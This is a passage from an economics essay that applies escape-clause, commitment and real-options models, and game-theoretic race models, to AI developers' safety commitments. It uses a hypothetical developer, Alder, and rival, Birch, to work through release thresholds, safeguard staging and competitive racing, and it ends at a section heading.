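Suppose Alder's reputation for keeping agreements is worth 10 a period to it, and Alder values each period at 80% of the one before. Losing that reputation for good would reduce its payoff by 10 × (0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 40. A real shock offers 60, so Alder abandons a rigid promise the first time a shock occurs, and everyone returns to −10 a period. If the agreement lets Alder leave for a penalty of 30, Alder accepts the penalty, because 30 is less than 40, and keeps the promise again afterwards. If the penalty were 50, Alder would abandon the promise rather than accept it.

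In this model, a government pays visibly and without being forced, because the other governments would otherwise treat it as a cheat. The international body only has to report whether it paid.

World trade rules offer some evidence. Under Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country could protect an industry that imports were seriously injuring, but it had to compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments used this clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Antidumping duties, which a country may charge on goods sold below fair value, required no compensation, and governments had used them more than 2,000 times since 1970. The compensation requirement did keep the use of Article XIX rare, but partly because governments turned to less demanding substitutes. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, negotiators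 responded by banning "voluntary" limits on exports, one of those substitutes, and removing the right to retaliate during the first three years of an Article XIX measure.

Anthropic's policy had the same weakness before February 2026. A footnote in the 2024 version let the company depart from its commitments if it made a public admission. Anthropic instead used its general power to amend the policy, which required no such admission.

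Exchange-rate systems have run into trouble both when devaluing was too easy and when it was too hard. The Bretton Woods system of fixed rates, set up after the Second World War, let a country devalue its currency in case of "fundamental disequilibrium", a term economists could not define. Governments invoked it often, and Rosendorff and Milner think this limited real cooperation. Europe's later Exchange Rate Mechanism made devaluing steadily harder, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992.

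### A floor with freedom above it

When nobody can charge for leaving a commitment, the only way to commit is to remove options in advance. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) asked which options to remove when only the person making the promise knows how severe the shock is. They studied people who save too little for retirement, and applied their analysis to government spending and to choices that affect other people.

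Applied to AI, the model has a developer, Alder, divide a fixed budget between speed and safety. The true value of speed in a given period is θ, which only Alder observes. Beforehand, everyone agrees that Alder should maximise θU(speed) + W(safety), where U and W measure the benefits of spending on speed and safety. When the time comes, Alder instead maximises θU(speed) + βW(safety), with β below 1. The strength of the temptation to favour speed is 1 − β.

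Amador and colleagues found that the best rule includes a minimum, which for Alder would be a minimum level of safety spending. Under a further condition, that minimum should be the only restriction on Alder's choice. Some cuts to safety are so deep that even the worst possible shock wouldn't justify them, so if Alder asks for one, it is because of temptation. Forbidding those cuts gives up no useful flexibility, and the best minimum is somewhat higher still.

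As an invented example, suppose the benefits are logarithmic, θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.8. The best floor is then 44% of the budget. In the calmest periods, Alder spends 62% on safety even without the floor. In the worst shock, it would like to spend 35% and its advance plan would have called for 40%, but the floor requires 44%. The floor is therefore too strict in a true emergency, because a looser one would also let Alder exaggerate lesser emergencies. If the temptation is stronger, with β at 0.6, the best floor rises to 48% and binds in six periods out of seven.

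The result depends on several conditions. The shock must be private, since otherwise the promise could depend on it. Everyone must know the direction of the temptation. The parties must be unable to pay each other to behave better. The shocks must also have an upper limit, because full discretion is best for some unbounded distributions. This last condition is doubtful for AI, where nobody can say how large a rival's next jump might be.

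For the floor to be the whole rule, the likelihood of shocks must not fall too steeply as they get larger. Formally, if F(θ) is the probability that the shock is at most θ, and f(θ) is its density, then F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) must never fall as θ rises towards the point where the floor binds. With β = 0.8, this allows the density to fall by up to about 6% for each 1% increase in θ. Many common distributions meet this condition, and nearly all do when the temptation is weak.

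Ambrus and Egorov corrected part of this work in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*. They showed that the best rule can require the promiser to waste resources, even in the most severe shock. So an exit that requires the promiser to waste resources can sometimes be better than a plain floor.

If outsiders can check the shock at some expense, a developer has a better option than binding itself completely or keeping full discretion. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, describe how the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, let governments set any tariff below an agreed cap but require verification before they exceed it. The best cap, they argue, balances the harm that free choice does to other countries against the cost of checking. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, found that this arrangement is the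 best possible when checking costs little enough. For Alder, that would mean choosing freely above a safety floor and having outsiders check its reasons before it goes below.

### What an AI developer could pay

A public admission is the easiest penalty to arrange for a developer that changes course, and OpenAI already requires one before it relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival. The admission also usefully warns others. But how much it harms the developer depends on how customers, staff and governments react, and it may do almost no harm once several companies have made the same admission.

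Requiring a board vote to change a commitment delays the decision and makes particular people answerable for it. However, directors who see customers leaving have much the same reasons to approve the change as the managers who propose it. Approval is harder to get if the voters answer to someone else, as with the trust that must approve some of Anthropic's risk reports.

Forfeited money is the only penalty that a company can set at an exact amount. Alder could deposit a sum with an outside trustee, who would give it to hospital security teams if Alder broke the promise. The deposit would need to grow with the company, since a sum that is painful this year may be trivial next year. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, showed that a penalty that falls on society in general cannot make a policymaker choose what is best for society, and suggested a personal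 penalty such as a salary cut. By that reasoning, executives' pay or shares would be a better deposit than the company's cash.

Outside review takes time and exposes secrets, but it is useful mainly because it tests whether a competitor's sudden advance is real. It has to be fast, because a three-month review will often finish after a rival has changed the situation again.

A developer must pay any of these prices again in each period that it departs from its commitment. In the trade model, the pressure is new each period, so a country that escapes can soon return. Birch's model stays on sale, so the pressure on Alder lasts. If a single payment of 30 released Alder for good, Alder would pay it even without a shock, since a gain of at least 10 in every period is worth at least 50 to it. Halac and Yared (2012), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks*, found that lasting shocks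 change the best rule for government budgets. What a government may do should then depend on its history, and severe shocks weaken its later discipline.

If reputation were a strong enough deterrent, all of this would be unnecessary, but it is weakest during a capability jump. Alder's loss from a damaged reputation is 40 only because it cares a good deal about later periods. If it valued each period at half the one before, the loss would be 10, too little to deter a breach even in ordinary times. A company that expects the coming year to settle who leads AI similarly gives little weight to later periods. Reputation also deters breaches only if someone notices and punishes them. Trading partners do both because a breach hurts them, whereas an AI company's customers may prefer the stronger model.

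The available penalties are therefore likely to be weak. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies fiscal rules for a government that faces only limited penalties. Under a condition on how shocks are distributed, the best rule is a single limit with the largest available penalty for any violation, however small. If the penalties are weak and severe shocks are rare, the best limit is one the government will break in the worst shocks.

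### Will a company use any exit it publishes?

Leaving out an escape clause doesn't hold a company to its commitment if the company can rewrite its whole policy. The realistic alternative to an escape clause with a penalty is therefore often an exit with no penalty. Critics expect companies to use any escape clause they write down, and the antidumping figures suggest the critics are right when the penalty for using it is small.

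Obstfeld's objection is harder to answer because it applies even when the penalty for exit is set correctly. Suppose a government has fixed its exchange rate but may devalue if it accepts a political penalty. If workers expect it to devalue, they demand higher wages to protect themselves. Higher wages cause unemployment, and the government devalues to relieve it. The workers' expectation thus causes the devaluation, although the same government, facing the same penalty, would have kept the rate fixed if they had expected it to.

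In one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, the good outcome has a devaluation in 13.5% of periods and a social loss of 1.90, compared with 2.16 for a rate that can never change. But the same penalty for devaluing can also lead to a bad outcome, with a devaluation in 44.6% of periods and a loss of 2.65. Setting the right penalty is therefore necessary, but it doesn't guarantee the good outcome. In these examples, only the good outcome was possible when the temptation was small and the policymaker was fairly unwilling to give in to expectations.

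Something similar could happen to Alder. If Birch expects Alder to leave its promise soon, Birch may hurry its own release, and the added pressure then drives Alder to leave. Customers who expect Alder to leave won't be surprised when it does, so leaving also harms its reputation less. Checking whether the shock is real helps only partly, because by then Birch's release has actually happened.

Obstfeld concluded that where the risk of the bad outcome is substantial, it might be best to set a prohibitively high penalty for leaving. This is most attractive for promises that no shock could justify breaking. If breaking Alder's promise harmed others by 70 instead of 25, even the gain of 60 would not make up for the harm, and allowing an exit would only add the risk that Alder might use it.

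## How can the flexibility in a safety plan be valued?

A developer that binds itself gives up the chance to respond to what it learns later. To judge whether to do so, it needs some idea of what that chance is worth, which economists estimate with real options valuation. A call option on a share is the right, but not the obligation, to buy the share later at a fixed price. A real option is the same kind of right to take a practical step, such as building a factory, releasing a model or abandoning a project. *Real Options Analysis*, a critique of the competing ways to value such rights, credits the term to Stewart Myers in 1977. The examples here involve a single decision-maker, because a rival can make waiting much less worthwhile.

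### Why the usual calculation goes wrong

Companies commonly decide whether to invest by calculating net present value (NPV). They add up the cash they expect from a project, giving less weight to later sums because money received sooner can earn interest, and subtract the cost. If the result is positive, they go ahead.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows the mistake with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%. The expected price is always $100, so the NPV of building now is

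−800 + 100 + 100/1.1 + 100/1.1² + … = −800 + 1,100 = $300

The firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. Half the time it would spend and earn nothing. The NPV of that plan is

0.5 × (−800/1.1 + 150/1.1 + 150/1.1² + …) = 0.5 × (−727 + 1,500) = $386

Waiting is worth $86 more than building now, even though the firm loses a year's sales, because it avoids owning an $800 factory that turns out to be worth $550. If the firm could always get its $800 back, it could build at once and sell if the price fell. Waiting would also gain nothing if the firm already knew next year's price or had to choose between now and never. The ordinary rule therefore fails only when a choice is irreversible, uncertain and postponable. Even then, the firm in Pindyck's example should build immediately if the factory costs less than $642 or the probability of a price rise is above 88%.

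NPV still works if the firm applies it to every available plan. Building today and building next year are alternatives, so the firm should compare them instead of asking only whether building today beats doing nothing.

### Learning before an irreversible step

Environmental economists developed a similar idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year studied what a decision-maker gains by waiting to develop land that could not be restored afterwards. The OECD calls this gain quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

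As an invented example, suppose Alder could publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, but couldn't recall them afterwards. Publishing brings benefits of 50. It has a 20% chance of doing harm of 200 and otherwise does none, so the expected harm is 40 and publishing now is worth 10. If Alder waits a year, it loses 5 of the benefits but learns from tests whether the model is harmful. It then publishes only if the model is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 45 = 36.

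Without the tests, Alder would publish after a year for an expected gain of 45 − 40 = 5. The information is therefore worth 36 − 5 = 31, which is the quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how this concept relates to the option value in investment theory. For Alder, the investment measure is the gain from waiting minus the gain from publishing now, or 36 − 10 = 26. It is 5 lower than the quasi-option value because it subtracts the loss from delay.

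The example assumes that the information arrives whether or not Alder publishes. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed such "independent learning". If only real use reveals the harm, Alder learns nothing by waiting a year. It would then do better to publish now, for 10, than to wait and publish for 5.

A small, reversible trial can avoid that choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, distinguishes a pilot from both waiting and full deployment. Waiting and piloting both keep the later decision open, but only a pilot gives the company experience in the meantime. Alder could run the model on its own servers for a few hundred vetted customers and shut it down if trouble appeared. Alder would learn less this way than by publishing the model, since people planning an attack are unlikely to apply.

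Irreversibility can be a reason to delay safeguards as well as risky releases, although people who favour delaying releases sometimes cite it as if it always supported caution. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. For example, a company can't recover money spent on a filter that turns out to be unnecessary. Which irreversible loss matters more depends on how large each could be. An unnecessary filter wastes only its budget, whereas the harm from published weights has no obvious limit.

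### How far must benefits exceed costs?

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) describes a hypothetical government deciding whether to build a canal through the Everglades, a wetland in Florida. The cost of the canal includes both construction and the lost value of the park. Because the damage would be permanent, the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin. The paper, published in final form as McDonald and Siegel (1986), gives a formula for that margin. Dixit and Pindyck later wrote a textbook on this approach.

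In Pindyck's notation, with b in place of his Greek letter, the rule is to act once V/I reaches b/(b − 1), where

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

| Symbol | General meaning | When Alder considers releasing a model |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value today of everything gained by acting now | Expected revenue and benefits to users, minus running costs |
| I | Cost that nobody can recover after acting | Launch costs plus the expected harm that Alder could not undo |
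| r | Interest rate on a safe loan | The same |
| δ | Payout rate, the share of V lost by each year of delay | A year's forgone revenue and benefits, divided by V |
| σ | Volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V | How much a typical year's news changes Alder's estimate of V |
| b | A number calculated from r, δ and σ | The same |

If r = 4%, δ = 4% and σ = 20%, then σ² = 0.04, r − δ = 0 and 2r/σ² = 2, so b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2. The threshold is 2/(2 − 1) = 2. If the unrecoverable costs of a release are 100, Alder should wait until the benefits are worth 200. At 150, releasing now would gain 50, but keeping the right to release later is worth about 56.

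The formula comes from comparing the option with a safe loan. Write F(V) for the value of the right to act. While Alder waits, the right pays nothing, so after allowing for risk its value must grow on average at the interest rate. If V moves in small random steps, this gives

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0

where F′ is the slope of F and F″ is the rate at which the slope changes. A solution is F = aVᵇ, with b as above and a constant a. At the threshold V*, the right must be worth exactly what acting brings, so F(V*) = V* − I. The slopes must match there as well, so F′(V*) = 1, since otherwise Alder could gain by acting a little earlier or later. Together these conditions give V* = I × b/(b − 1).

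The threshold rises with volatility and falls with the cost of delay. With the other numbers unchanged, it increases from 2 to 2.8 if σ is 30%, and to 3.7 if σ is 40%. Doubling the payout rate to 8% lowers it to 1.4, because each year of waiting then costs more. If waiting cost nothing, Alder would never release the model.

For AI, the cost I is probably at least as uncertain as V, because it includes the harm. McDonald and Siegel also solved the case where both are uncertain, and the rule still depends on the ratio of V to I. If the harm is as volatile as the benefits, moves independently of them, and is not expected to rise or fall on average, the threshold rises from 2 to about 2.6.

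### Building a safeguard in stages

Alder can also do part of a job now and leave the rest until it knows more. In another invented example, it needs a safeguard only if a capability jump comes. Building the full safeguard now costs 100. Alder could instead spend 20 now on readiness, such as hiring engineers and testing a design, and 90 more only if the jump comes. If it does nothing now and the jump comes, an emergency build will cost 250.

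With a 40% chance of a jump, the expected costs are:

- full safeguard now: 100
- readiness first: 20 + 0.4 × 90 = 56
- no preparation: 0.4 × 250 = 100

Readiness is a real option. Alder pays 20 for the right to finish the safeguard for 90 instead of 250. The best plan costs 100 without readiness and 56 with it, including the 20, so the flexibility has a net value of 44.

If p is the chance of a jump, staging has an expected cost of 20 + 90p. This is less than the cost of building everything now (100) if p is below 88.9%, and less than the expected cost of doing nothing in advance (250p) if p is above 12.5%. Alder's engineers could therefore disagree about whether the chance is 20% or 80% and still agree on the plan.

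This range is too generous because it leaves out the time needed to build the safeguard. Suppose that after the jump, Alder needs three months to finish the safeguard if it has prepared and six if it hasn't. Each month without the safeguard means harm if Alder keeps selling the model, or lost income if it stops.

| Cost of each month without the safeguard | Full safeguard now | Readiness first | No preparation | Chances of a jump for which staging is cheapest |
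|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 56 | 100 | 12.5% to 88.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 68 | 124 | 10.5% to 66.7% |
| 50 | 100 | 116 | 220 | 6.5% to 33.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 176 | 340 | 4.3% to 20.5% |

*Expected costs at a 40% chance of a jump*

As the cost of delay rises, the range narrows and moves towards lower probabilities. At a 40% chance of a jump, Alder should build the whole safeguard now if a month's delay costs more than about 37. Alder therefore has more reason to finish a safeguard in advance when it takes a long time to build, unless Alder can prepare in a way that shortens the wait.

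Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, seem at first to show the opposite. They studied a factory that costs $6 million to build, with spending limited to $1 million a year. The owner can pause at any time, so each instalment buys the right to pay the next. With r = 2%, δ = 6% and σ = 20%, the owner should start only if a finished factory would be worth at least $11.02 million today. If the owner could build the factory instantly, $8.6 million would be enough. The threshold is higher when building takes time because the owner forgoes six years of earnings before the factory opens.

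However, their factory has no deadline, and opening it late only postpones the income. A safeguard is more like a flood wall, which has to be finished before the water arrives. Another of their results does apply to safeguards. The required value falls as the work proceeds, to $5.21 million with $3 million left to spend and $1.82 million with $1 million left, because only the remaining cost counts. Evidence too weak to justify starting a safeguard can therefore be enough to justify finishing one that is half built.

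Alder may also learn from the early stages. Majd and Pindyck leave such learning out of their model, but they cite work by Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman in which each stage reduces the uncertainty about the finished project. A project with a negative NPV can then be worth starting, because the first stage may reveal that it is better than expected, and the owner can stop if it isn't. For this reason, a cheap prototype of a filter could be worth building even if the filter will probably fail.

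### Can anyone put numbers on safety?

The formula was designed for assets like oil fields. Pindyck's main derivation requires an asset, or a mix of assets, whose price moves exactly with V, so that a firm can observe how investors price the risk. No traded asset has a price that moves exactly with the safety of an AI model. Pindyck shows that a firm can still calculate an answer by choosing its own discount rate, but that it has no theory for finding the correct rate without strong assumptions about people's attitudes to risk.

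Even the direction of an effect can depend on the assumptions. Suppose the interest rate in the release example rises from 4% to 8%. Pindyck holds the payout rate fixed, which raises the threshold from 2 to 2.8. McDonald and Siegel hold the expected growth of V fixed, so the payout rate rises with the interest rate and the threshold falls to 1.6. Both calculations are correct, but a company that wanted to release its model sooner could choose the one with the lower threshold.

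The other inputs are almost as uncertain. Majd and Pindyck warn that V, δ and σ may be difficult or impossible to estimate accurately, even though they were considering factories. The standard formula also assumes that V moves in many small steps, but developers worry about sudden jumps. The staged example handles a jump directly but relies on a guessed probability.

Rare disasters are a worse problem because the choice can depend on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose that an emergency build leaves a 1% chance of a disaster costing 100,000, a staged build leaves a 0.1% chance, and a full safeguard built now leaves none. Ignoring the monthly costs of delay, the expected cost of the staged build at a 40% chance of a jump is 20 + 0.4 × (90 + 100) = 96, which is slightly less than the 100 it costs to build the full safeguard now. If the staged build leaves a 0.2% chance instead, its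 expected cost rises to 136, and Alder should build the full safeguard now. No test Alder could run would distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%.

The method is still useful, most of all for finding out which beliefs would change the plan. A company that refuses to estimate the value of waiting still has to choose whether to wait, and plain NPV in effect sets that value at zero. Rough guesses are enough when one choice is best for every probability between 12.5% and 88.9%. But if the answer depends on a tenth of a percentage point, Alder should distrust any precise figure and decide openly how much it would pay to avoid a disaster.

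### Why companies fail to stop

These calculations assume that the company will make the right choice when the time comes. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that companies often don't. In their account, flexibility comes from being able to abandon a project, so paying in instalments is worth little if the company never stops paying. A share option has a market price that its holder can't influence and usually an expiry date, whereas a research project typically has neither. When a team misses its target, it has shown only that it failed with that much time and money, so it can always propose another method or market.

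Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". Incentives make it worse. An executive with twenty projects can easily give one up, but the manager of that project may see their career ending with it. People at one technology firm used "death row" for projects that the company had formally recognised it should end but kept reprieving.

Their remedy is to be rigid early on, with milestones, strict deadlines and a narrow list of permitted directions. They accept that this has a drawback, since a project that fails at its original task may stumble on something valuable. They also doubt that a whole firm can bind itself this way, because ignoring a promising discovery may not be rational when the time comes. This is the time inconsistency Kydland and Prescott described. Nobody inside the company can impose a deadline on the board the way the board can on a team.

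The objection is serious for safety plans. Suppose Alder intends to abandon a model if it fails a safety test. After a failure, the team can retrain the model, question the test or suggest a narrower release, and each of these may be reasonable. Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests posed a similar difficulty.

Alder may also fail to continue when it should. The staged plan depends on the directors spending the 90 when the jump comes. If they sometimes refuse and end up paying 250 for an emergency build, staging is still cheapest at a 40% chance of a jump as long as they follow through at least 31% of the time. At an 80% chance, they must follow through at least 94% of the time. Otherwise Alder should build everything now, while it is still willing to.

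In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow reply that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility. A firm can also delay a project, change its scale or design it for several uses. They object to rigid criteria because a company writes them when it knows least. In their example, an expedition searching for gold sails up an unmapped river and must change course as it learns where the river goes. A captain who followed the original instructions exactly might run aground.

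McGrath and colleagues blame bad management, not real options theory, for projects that run too long. They suggest that a company can publicly state a spending limit, replace the managers, invite outside pressure, or separate the people who start a project from those who evaluate it. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal reply that this treats a strategic trade-off as only a problem of implementation, because a firm that stops projects efficiently will miss some discoveries however good its managers are.

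Adner and Levinthal seem to have the stronger case for safety plans, because stopping too late is worse relative to stopping too early than it is for products. Alder loses a product if it stops a model too early, but the harm from stopping too late may be permanent. McGrath and colleagues are right, though, that a fixed test can become outdated, as the cyber and mathematics benchmarks did in 2026. Separating the people who build a model from those who decide whether it has failed helps with both problems, because an independent evaluator can update a test without having a product to protect.

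Other economists expect companies to correct themselves. Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, suggest that firms which ignore valuable options do badly, so organisations develop rules of thumb to counter their biases. Zardkoohi (2004), in *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?*, argues that pouring money into failing projects mostly happens outside unregulated, profit-seeking companies, and that firms need freedom over when to act if returns are volatile. *Real Options Logic Revisited*, a later study of product innovation, gives real options thinking partial support: firms that committed resources in stages had higher sales of new products, but neither starting small nor moving resources between projects had a direct effect on its own.

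These replies depend on the company suffering from its own mistakes. A firm that keeps a hopeless product alive loses its own money and may learn to stop sooner. But when a developer puts off a safeguard for too long, much of the harm falls on other people, so the developer may never see the mistake in its profits.

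## How does a rival change the value of waiting?

A share option is a contract, so only its holder can use it up. Alder's option to release a model later has no such protection, so Birch may release one first. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, notes that few real options are legally guaranteed, with patents and oil leases among the exceptions.

### The threshold with a rival

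In the earlier release example, Alder had no rival and waited until the benefits V were twice the unrecoverable costs I. McDonald and Siegel also studied a project whose value can drop to zero at any moment. One of their examples is an innovator without a patent, whose product becomes worthless when someone else launches a better one.

Let h be the average rate per year at which such a rival arrives, and F(V) the value of Alder's right to release. In each short interval dt, Alder loses the whole right with probability h × dt, which costs it hF a year on average. The equation for F then becomes

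½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − (r + h)F = 0

The solution is still F = aVᵇ, but b must now satisfy

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b = r + h

With r = δ = 4% and σ = 20%, this simplifies to b² − b = 2 + 50h. The threshold is still b/(b − 1).

- With no rival, b = 2 and the threshold is 2.00.
- With h = 0.1, or one arrival every ten years on average, b = 3.19 and the threshold is 1.46.
- With h = 0.5, or one every two years, b = 5.72 and the threshold is 1.21.

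If the costs are 100 and the benefits 150, Alder should wait when it has no rival and release at once when h is 0.1. Even when h is 0.5, it should release only if the benefits are at least 121. Since the costs include the expected harm, having a rival doesn't justify a release that does more harm than good.

In the model, Birch's arrival eliminates Alder's opportunity if Alder has waited, but does not affect an AI model Alder has already released. Neither assumption is realistic for AI. Customers can switch to a later model, and the best model rarely stays the best for long. Birch's release also takes sales from Alder whether or not Alder has already released its own. Birch gives Alder a reason to hurry only if Alder would lose more to Birch by waiting than by releasing first.

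Suppose instead that coming second costs Alder a fraction of V, after which it can still release whenever it likes and has no further rivals to fear. The thresholds are then:

| Share of V lost by coming second | h = 0.1 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 1.71 | 1.49 |
| 50% | 1.54 | 1.29 |
| All | 1.46 | 1.21 |

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers one guess at the share. In its model of three competing labs, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize by about 2.5 against each rival. At that rate, Alder's seven-month wait for its filter would cut its chance of winning from 33% to 23%. The prize is half of what the labs stand to gain, so Alder would lose about 16% of its total expected gain. Gan chose the 2.5 to make the simulated labs race at an assumed speed, rather than measuring it from market data.

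### Racing to be first, and waiting together

*Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a synthesis of research on option games, points out that models with random arrivals don't explain why the competitor enters when it does. Birch is making the same calculation as Alder.

Suppose a release costs 100 and only the first firm to release gets its value, V. If Alder plans to release when V reaches 200, Birch does best by releasing at 199. Alder then prefers 198, and so on down to just above 100, where waiting has lost all its value. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed this process, called pre-emption, in 1985. Weeds uses their principle that the first and second firms must end up equally well off, since otherwise one would change its timing. If second place were worth 30, neither firm would release first for a profit below 30, and the undercutting would stop at 130.

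Grenadier (2002) reached a similar result for firms that compete by adding capacity. Competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting, and firms invest once they expect to do slightly better than break even.

Rivals don't always rush, however. In Weeds's model, two firms can each pay a fixed cost to start research on the same patent. Success comes at random, so the firm that starts second may still win. The patent's value also rises and falls unpredictably. Once one firm starts, the other has less reason to wait, because it could lose the patent at any time. Starting first therefore prompts the rival to start sooner, so a firm may prefer not to start at all. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody sprints.

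In Weeds's formulas, a rival's effect depends on how volatile the patent's value is. The examples here assume a research cost of 100, a discovery rate of 10% a year for each active firm, an interest rate of 4%, and a patent whose value isn't expected to grow. At 20% volatility, a lone firm waits until the patent is worth 280. With two firms, the first starts at 156, barely above the 140 at which a lone firm breaks even, and the second starts at 349. At 50% volatility, a lone firm waits until 689, but two rivals can both hold off until 1,181. They could still rush in that case, but Weeds expects them not to because both do better by waiting.

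AI developers are already racing, so this result probably applies best to steps that none of them has yet taken. For example, each developer might hold off on letting models direct their own research if it expected that, if it started, the others would follow within weeks.

A firm can also invest early to discourage its rivals. Nalin Kulatilaka and Enrico Perotti (1998) modelled an early investment that lowers a firm's later costs, so that a competitor stays out or produces less. If this advantage is large enough, more uncertainty makes early investment more attractive, because the low-cost firm gains a great deal in a big market and loses comparatively little in a small one. A safeguard could deter Birch in this way only if customers or regulators insisted on it, since Alder could then sell at once while Birch was still building its own.

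### What models of AI races predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability matters more to who wins than skimping on safety does. The teams' enmity e measures how much each team minds losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

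If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that is more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

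Later models mostly give similar results for the effect of adding competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that quits would still suffer a disaster caused by another.

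Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. The 75% is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between these figures are more informative than the figures themselves. Three racing labs take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in every field. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen that period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. The labs race partly because each counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, and partly because speed wins customers from the others. With only one of these reasons, they would race much more slowly.

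The models disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster slows anyone down. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't. Let π be the chance that an AGI is safe, D the loss to each player if it isn't, I the cost of deployment, and S the second player's share of the prize V. The payoffs are

- first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: SπV − (1 − π)D

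The disaster term is the same whichever player deploys first, so it cancels when a player compares going first with letting the rival do so. Going first is better once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. With π = 0.8, I = 100 and S = 0, that threshold is 125. But if D = 1,000, deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 375. Tan calls the range between 125 and 375 the "suicide region", where each player deploys at an expected loss because the other would otherwise do so.

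This result depends heavily on second place being worthless. If the second player kept 40% of the prize, both thresholds would be 625 and the region would disappear. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that both players wait while safety improves.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes that possibility. In its model, two firms each choose a speed, from a full stop to a maximum of 1, and can respond to each other. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's capability raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

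If the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant λ, permanent restraint is impossible when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by changing course. Between these cutoffs, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other, as with Obstfeld's exchange rates. With α = 0.4, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 5% and 20% a year. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.8, they fall to 2% and 8%. A risk of 10% a year, which was compatible with either outcome at g = 0.5, then rules out constant racing.

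The risk of a shared disaster can restrain rivals if a pause lowers the danger and each firm can see that the other has paused. Fudenberg and Koh show that hidden internal AI models make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowledge of rivals adds to the danger. Their teams choose once and can't react, so they can use that knowledge only to judge when cutting corners would benefit them. Developers release AI models every few months and do react to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to whether they should disclose internal progress.

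It is less clear whether one firm's restraint slows the others. According to a UChicago Harris (2026) summary of work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down if a company credibly commits to doing so. Gan finds that after a small slowdown by one of N equal labs, the others also slow only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would keep without it. Any prize is enough with two labs, but it must be more than three times that amount with three labs and more than eight times with four. Even when rivals slow down, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab.

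A little evidence also comes from people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 behavioural study, pairs of participants raced over at least five rounds. Unsafe moves earned more and gave faster progress, but raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Falling behind drove players to take unsafe actions. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the game doesn't test how people treat a disaster that everyone shares.

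### Releases and safeguards pull in different directions

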